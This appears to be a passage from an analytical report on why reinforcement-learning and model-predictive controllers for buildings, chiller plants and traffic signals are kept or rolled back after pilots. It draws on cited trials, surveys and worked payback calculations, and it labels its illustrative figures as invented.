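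Lemgo, Google and Meta are three of the 16 projects. For most of the other 13, public accounts don't show whether the owner eventually kept or dropped the controller. The true number of rollbacks could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than ten.

A lack of published results after a pilot is weak evidence of either success or failure. A grant may have run out, the researcher may have changed jobs, or the owner may see no reason to publish. Meta's control policy had been running since 2021, but the company did not publish its results until 2024, so the lack of results in 2023 was not a sign of failure.

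A lack of published results is only weak evidence that a pilot ended in a rollback, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose owners roll back half of all pilots, and 90% of those who do publish nothing, compared with 60% of those who keep the controller. The chance that an unpublished pilot ended in a rollback is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, compared with 50% for all pilots.

### After the Google and Trane trials

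There is no public record of whether or how the best-known building pilot ended. Luo and colleagues closed their 2022 paper with plans to build simulators of many different plants and make it easier for facility managers to teach the controller. They also wrote that large-scale use would require installing it at new sites with little engineering at each. Facility managers had expected the controller to match the old rules within a few weeks.

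Neither company seems to have announced a product based on BCOOLER or an end to the work. Trane sells Autonomous Control with BrainBox AI, a service that works with its existing building controllers (Trane, 2025). Its parent company, Trane Technologies, also lists research on RL by its BrainBox AI Lab. In September 2025, Trane extended a separate chiller-plant program to data centers and presented it as a way to simplify complex programming (Trane, 2025). None of this establishes that the products use RL or anything learned from BCOOLER.

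The two plants probably went back to their ordinary control rules when the experiments ended, because those rules applied unless an operator switched the AI on. That would count as a rollback only if the owners had planned to keep using the AI.

VivaCity's work continued for at least a few years after its first street trials. According to UKTIN (2023), a British telecoms innovation network, the company was developing a test of 5G networking for its RL signal control. Greater Manchester's transport authority told CiTTi Magazine that the trial allowed direct comparison with SCOOT and MOVA. A full comparison with SCOOT would be especially useful because the trial area was one of the region's larger SCOOT networks, but the published savings figures don't include one.

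The authority also valued the project's roughly 200 sensors because they counted pedestrians, which its older equipment did poorly. A city can keep using such sensors after it turns off the learned policy, so a continuing contract with the vendor does not prove that RL still controls the lights.

Recent statements from cities are mostly about expansion, which cities have more reason to announce than withdrawal. In April 2026, Toronto was adding smart signals in North York. A city official said that in an earlier test the signals had matched the work of traffic staff and sometimes done slightly better (CP24's *AI-controlled traffic lights coming to Yonge Street as part of Toronto’s plan* (2026)). Hayward, California, reported smoother traffic on two routes (City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026)). Neither city makes clear whether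 its system learns.

Kelowna, Canada, plans a yearly test that would make such claims easier to check. The City of Kelowna's *We just saved residents 20,000 hours* describes adaptive signals at 35 intersections that engineers will turn off once a year to compare them with ordinary timing. The test should reveal whether traffic patterns have changed or the old signals would now do just as well. Because the shutdown is part of the evaluation, a news report that the signals are "off" would not be evidence of failure.

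### Adaptive signals that agencies switched off

Systems without a learned policy have a better-documented history. Agencies have spent decades using adaptive signals, which adjust their timing to current traffic, usually with fixed formulas. The US National Academies surveyed 45 agencies for *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (2010). One had decided against installing a system. Of the 44 that had tried adaptive control, 38 still had a working system and six (14%) had stopped. Five of those six had shut their systems down, and one had removed a system after a trial period.

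| Agency | Reasons for stopping |
|---|---|
| First | Poor detector layout and other operational problems |
| Second | Budget cuts, staff moved to other work, construction that removed many detectors |
| Third | Operational problems; most signals went back to coordinated actuated control |
| Fourth | Incompatible with signals that limit traffic entering a highway |
| Fifth | No benefit to traffic; hardware and software problems |
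| Sixth (trial only) | The system could not communicate properly with local controllers |

The agencies gave few details, and the survey suggests that several problems usually occurred together. Only the fifth agency reported that adaptive control brought no benefit. None of the six gave legal liability as a reason. A controller can lose its support without getting any worse, as happened at the second agency, where the people who understood it moved to other jobs while builders were digging up its detectors.

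In a National Academies survey, about 90% of agencies with at least 50 adaptive intersections said they would install the same system again, compared with 47% of agencies with fewer. The National Academies attributes the gap to the larger agencies' bigger staffs, greater expertise and closer attention from vendors. RL street trials have involved between one and 15 intersections each, so they resemble the less satisfied group. A small pilot may fail to win support even if the same controller would be worth running across a whole city.

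Adaptive signals cost less to maintain physically than ordinary signals, but they needed more time from engineers who understood how the system made its decisions. The National Academies found that agencies often overlooked the extra staff time when they bought a system, and that most were short of staff. Installation cost about $65,000 per intersection. Half of the agencies named high cost as the main obstacle to expansion, and 13% named poor performance.

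The clearest rollback occurred in Omaha, Nebraska, where the city turned off its adaptive signal system during the afternoon rush. The Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (2021) describes the system, which covered nine intersections along Dodge Street and six on other major roads. Travel times on Dodge Street did not improve in the first stage. After engineers made changes, travel times fell slightly but were still longer than under the old timing, usually by less than 10%. Side streets also had longer delays in most conditions.

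The adaptive signals responded sensibly when traffic fell during the COVID-19 lockdown. The researchers concluded that adaptive control could adjust to unusual conditions but could not beat fixed timing in normal traffic. A trial limited to unusual days could have led to the opposite decision.

The 2021 document's section on benefits stated that better traffic would let the state extend the technology, but its conclusion reported longer travel times. The nearby city of Lincoln was also considering the system for another road. A note added in 2025 records that both cities had returned to traditional control because the expected benefits did not appear, and that the state has no plans to use adaptive signals in its own projects.

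This case meets both conditions for a rollback, a plan to expand and a later decision to stop. But the system did not learn its policy in a simulator, so the case is not evidence of a sim-to-real failure. It also shows that the public may hear of a withdrawal late, since a reader of the original document would have expected expansion.

Engineers can also reject advice before any controller takes over. Google's Green Light service recommends changes to signal timing to reduce stops. Engineers in Manchester often ignored its recommendations because they had timed the lights to help buses or keep traffic out of residential areas, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* If an RL policy controlled the lights directly and aimed only to reduce stops, the engineers would have reason to turn it off.

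### The labor behind a working controller

In buildings, a controller can perform well and still cost too much to keep. It is hard to know how often this happens, because only 13 of the 104 papers reviewed by Khabbazi and colleagues cover costs. The most detailed accounts of labor are for MPC, but RL needs many of the same sensors and connections.

Installing MPC in a house took 190 engineer-days. The team would not have to repeat 150 days of that work, such as developing the method. The other 40 days went to work needed in every new house, including installing devices, calibration and troubleshooting. At $1,000 a day, those 40 days would cost $40,000. An owner who spends $2,000 a year on heating and cooling and saves 16%, the average for homes in the review's more reliable tests, would need 125 years to recover that cost. The Indiana team later estimated that another MPC house would take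 nine days, which would shorten the payback period to 28 years, still longer than most heat pumps last.

A separate MPC project, covering two floors of an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, took 239 person-days:

| Task | Person-days | Needed again at another office? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 70 | Partly |
| Building and integrating the model | 79 | Partly |
| Writing the controller software | 30 | Mostly not |
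| Commissioning, connection to the building management system, and maintenance | 60 | Yes |

The last column is a judgment, since the published breakdown is by task. It suggests that a second office would take between 60 and 209 days. The published figures also combine maintenance with commissioning, so they don't show what the controller would need each year after installation.

Other teams report far less work. One installed its hardware and connected its system in a week, and another estimated up to three days of staff time for installation, approvals and troubleshooting. One MPC system needed only $975 of equipment, and its developers calculated that the infrastructure would pay for itself in 13 heating months. They spent another $7,330 on instruments to measure the savings, mostly for research. A commercial owner could skip those instruments but would find it harder to tell whether the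 controller was still saving anything.

### When a 13% saving does not cover upkeep

The payback time depends on what is left of the saving after upkeep:

payback time = installation cost / (saving × annual energy bill − annual upkeep)

Suppose installing a controller in an office takes 60 days at $1,000 a day, or $60,000. It then needs one day of an engineer's time each month and $2,000 a year for software and weather forecasts, so upkeep costs $14,000 a year. The controller saves 13%, the average cost saving in commercial buildings in the review's more reliable tests. The other figures are invented.

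| Annual heating and cooling bill | Saving | Left after upkeep | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $6,500 | −$7,500 | Never |
| $100,000 | $13,000 | −$1,000 | Never |
| $200,000 | $26,000 | $12,000 | 5 years |
| $400,000 | $52,000 | $38,000 | 1.6 years |

The saving covers upkeep only if the bill is above about $108,000. In the two smaller offices, the owner would lose money every year even if installation were free. Switching the controller off would make sense, even though it had met its energy target.

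Returning control to the baseline controller lengthens payback because upkeep costs continue while RL is off. If RL is off one day in five, roughly the share lost in the Indiana trial, the saving in the $200,000 office falls to $20,800 and payback takes almost nine years instead of five.

The owner may also have a cheaper way to save energy. The Berkeley office project shows this well. Over 31 days of tests in mild autumn weather, MPC cut the energy use of the rooftop heating and cooling units by about 40%. The laboratory's own engineers then programmed simple schedules that changed the supply air temperature with the weather, as MPC had done. These kept much of the saving with far less complexity, according to Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*

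In that case ordinary control returned because the trial had found a better rule. If a similar rule saved 9% in the invented $200,000 office, the advanced controller would add only four percentage points, or $8,000 a year, which would not cover its upkeep. Nagy and colleagues cite a simulation in which ASHRAE's Guideline 36 rules matched both RL and optimization-based control when energy use was the only objective. They expect RL to be more useful when it has to plan ahead for changing prices, weather or occupancy, which simple rules handle less well.

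### How a project loses its operators

Henze and colleagues' paper draws on a 2023 workshop of researchers, start-ups, building-technology companies and government officials. It is not a survey of building operators, so the operators' views appear mostly secondhand. Workshop participants said that a few complaints from occupants, or one frustrated operator, can end a project however much it saves, a problem that energy figures would not show.

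Operators may distrust a new controller before it arrives. The head of QCoefficient, which sells advanced control for large buildings, told the workshop that earlier vendors had promised to "optimize" buildings and failed to deliver. Officials and utility staff also regarded savings from control as fragile because a controller, unlike insulation, needs upkeep and stops saving energy when a connection fails or an operator turns it off. Data center operators have become more cautious too, according to the surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues.

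A single bad week could matter more than a good annual average. The Indiana house was cold at the start of its trial, while the policy was still adjusting its weights. The residents knew they were part of an experiment, but an office manager who received a similar complaint about the cold on the second day might not have waited for the policy to improve.

As far as Henze and colleagues know, Siemens ended its work on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls disbanded its MPC team around 2019. These decisions covered whole product lines rather than individual buildings, and neither involved RL. After its Siemens project, the research team concluded that lower operating costs alone probably could not justify the initial investment in ordinary buildings.

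### Economics or faulty policies?

Henze and colleagues argue that many obstacles to advanced control are not fundamentally technological, and that many of the technological ones have little to do with algorithms. They think companies struggle more to get sensor data, permission to change setpoints and the trust of building staff. If they are right, even RL policies with no sim-to-real gap would rarely be used in practice.

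The history of MPC supports this view. Although MPC doesn't depend on a learned policy, Nagy and colleagues rate its use in the heating and cooling industry as "low", one step above their "very low" for RL. Adaptive traffic signals also ran into cost and staffing problems. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that ordinary PID control is cheap and that engineers are familiar with setting it up, so using RL in a building has to be justified.

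Economic reasons for ending a trial overlap with faults in the control policy. Nagy and colleagues list RL's need for data as its main barrier, and that need is a weakness of the learning method itself. At the chiller plants, engineers spent much of their time testing whether the networks responded to actions, rewriting constraints and watching for decisions based on bad readings. A company would record all this work as labor, but some of it was needed only because the policy could not yet be trusted to run alone.

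A log of upkeep hours by cause would help separate the two. Suppose the engineer in the invented office spends nine of the twelve days each year on sensors and connections, and three on the policy. A flawless policy would then save only $3,000 of the $14,000 upkeep. If the proportions were reversed, it would save $9,000, and the $100,000 office would go from losing $1,000 a year to gaining $8,000. The five Indiana interruptions all came from measurement systems and outside software links, which fits the first case. But one month in one house is too little evidence to generalize to larger buildings.
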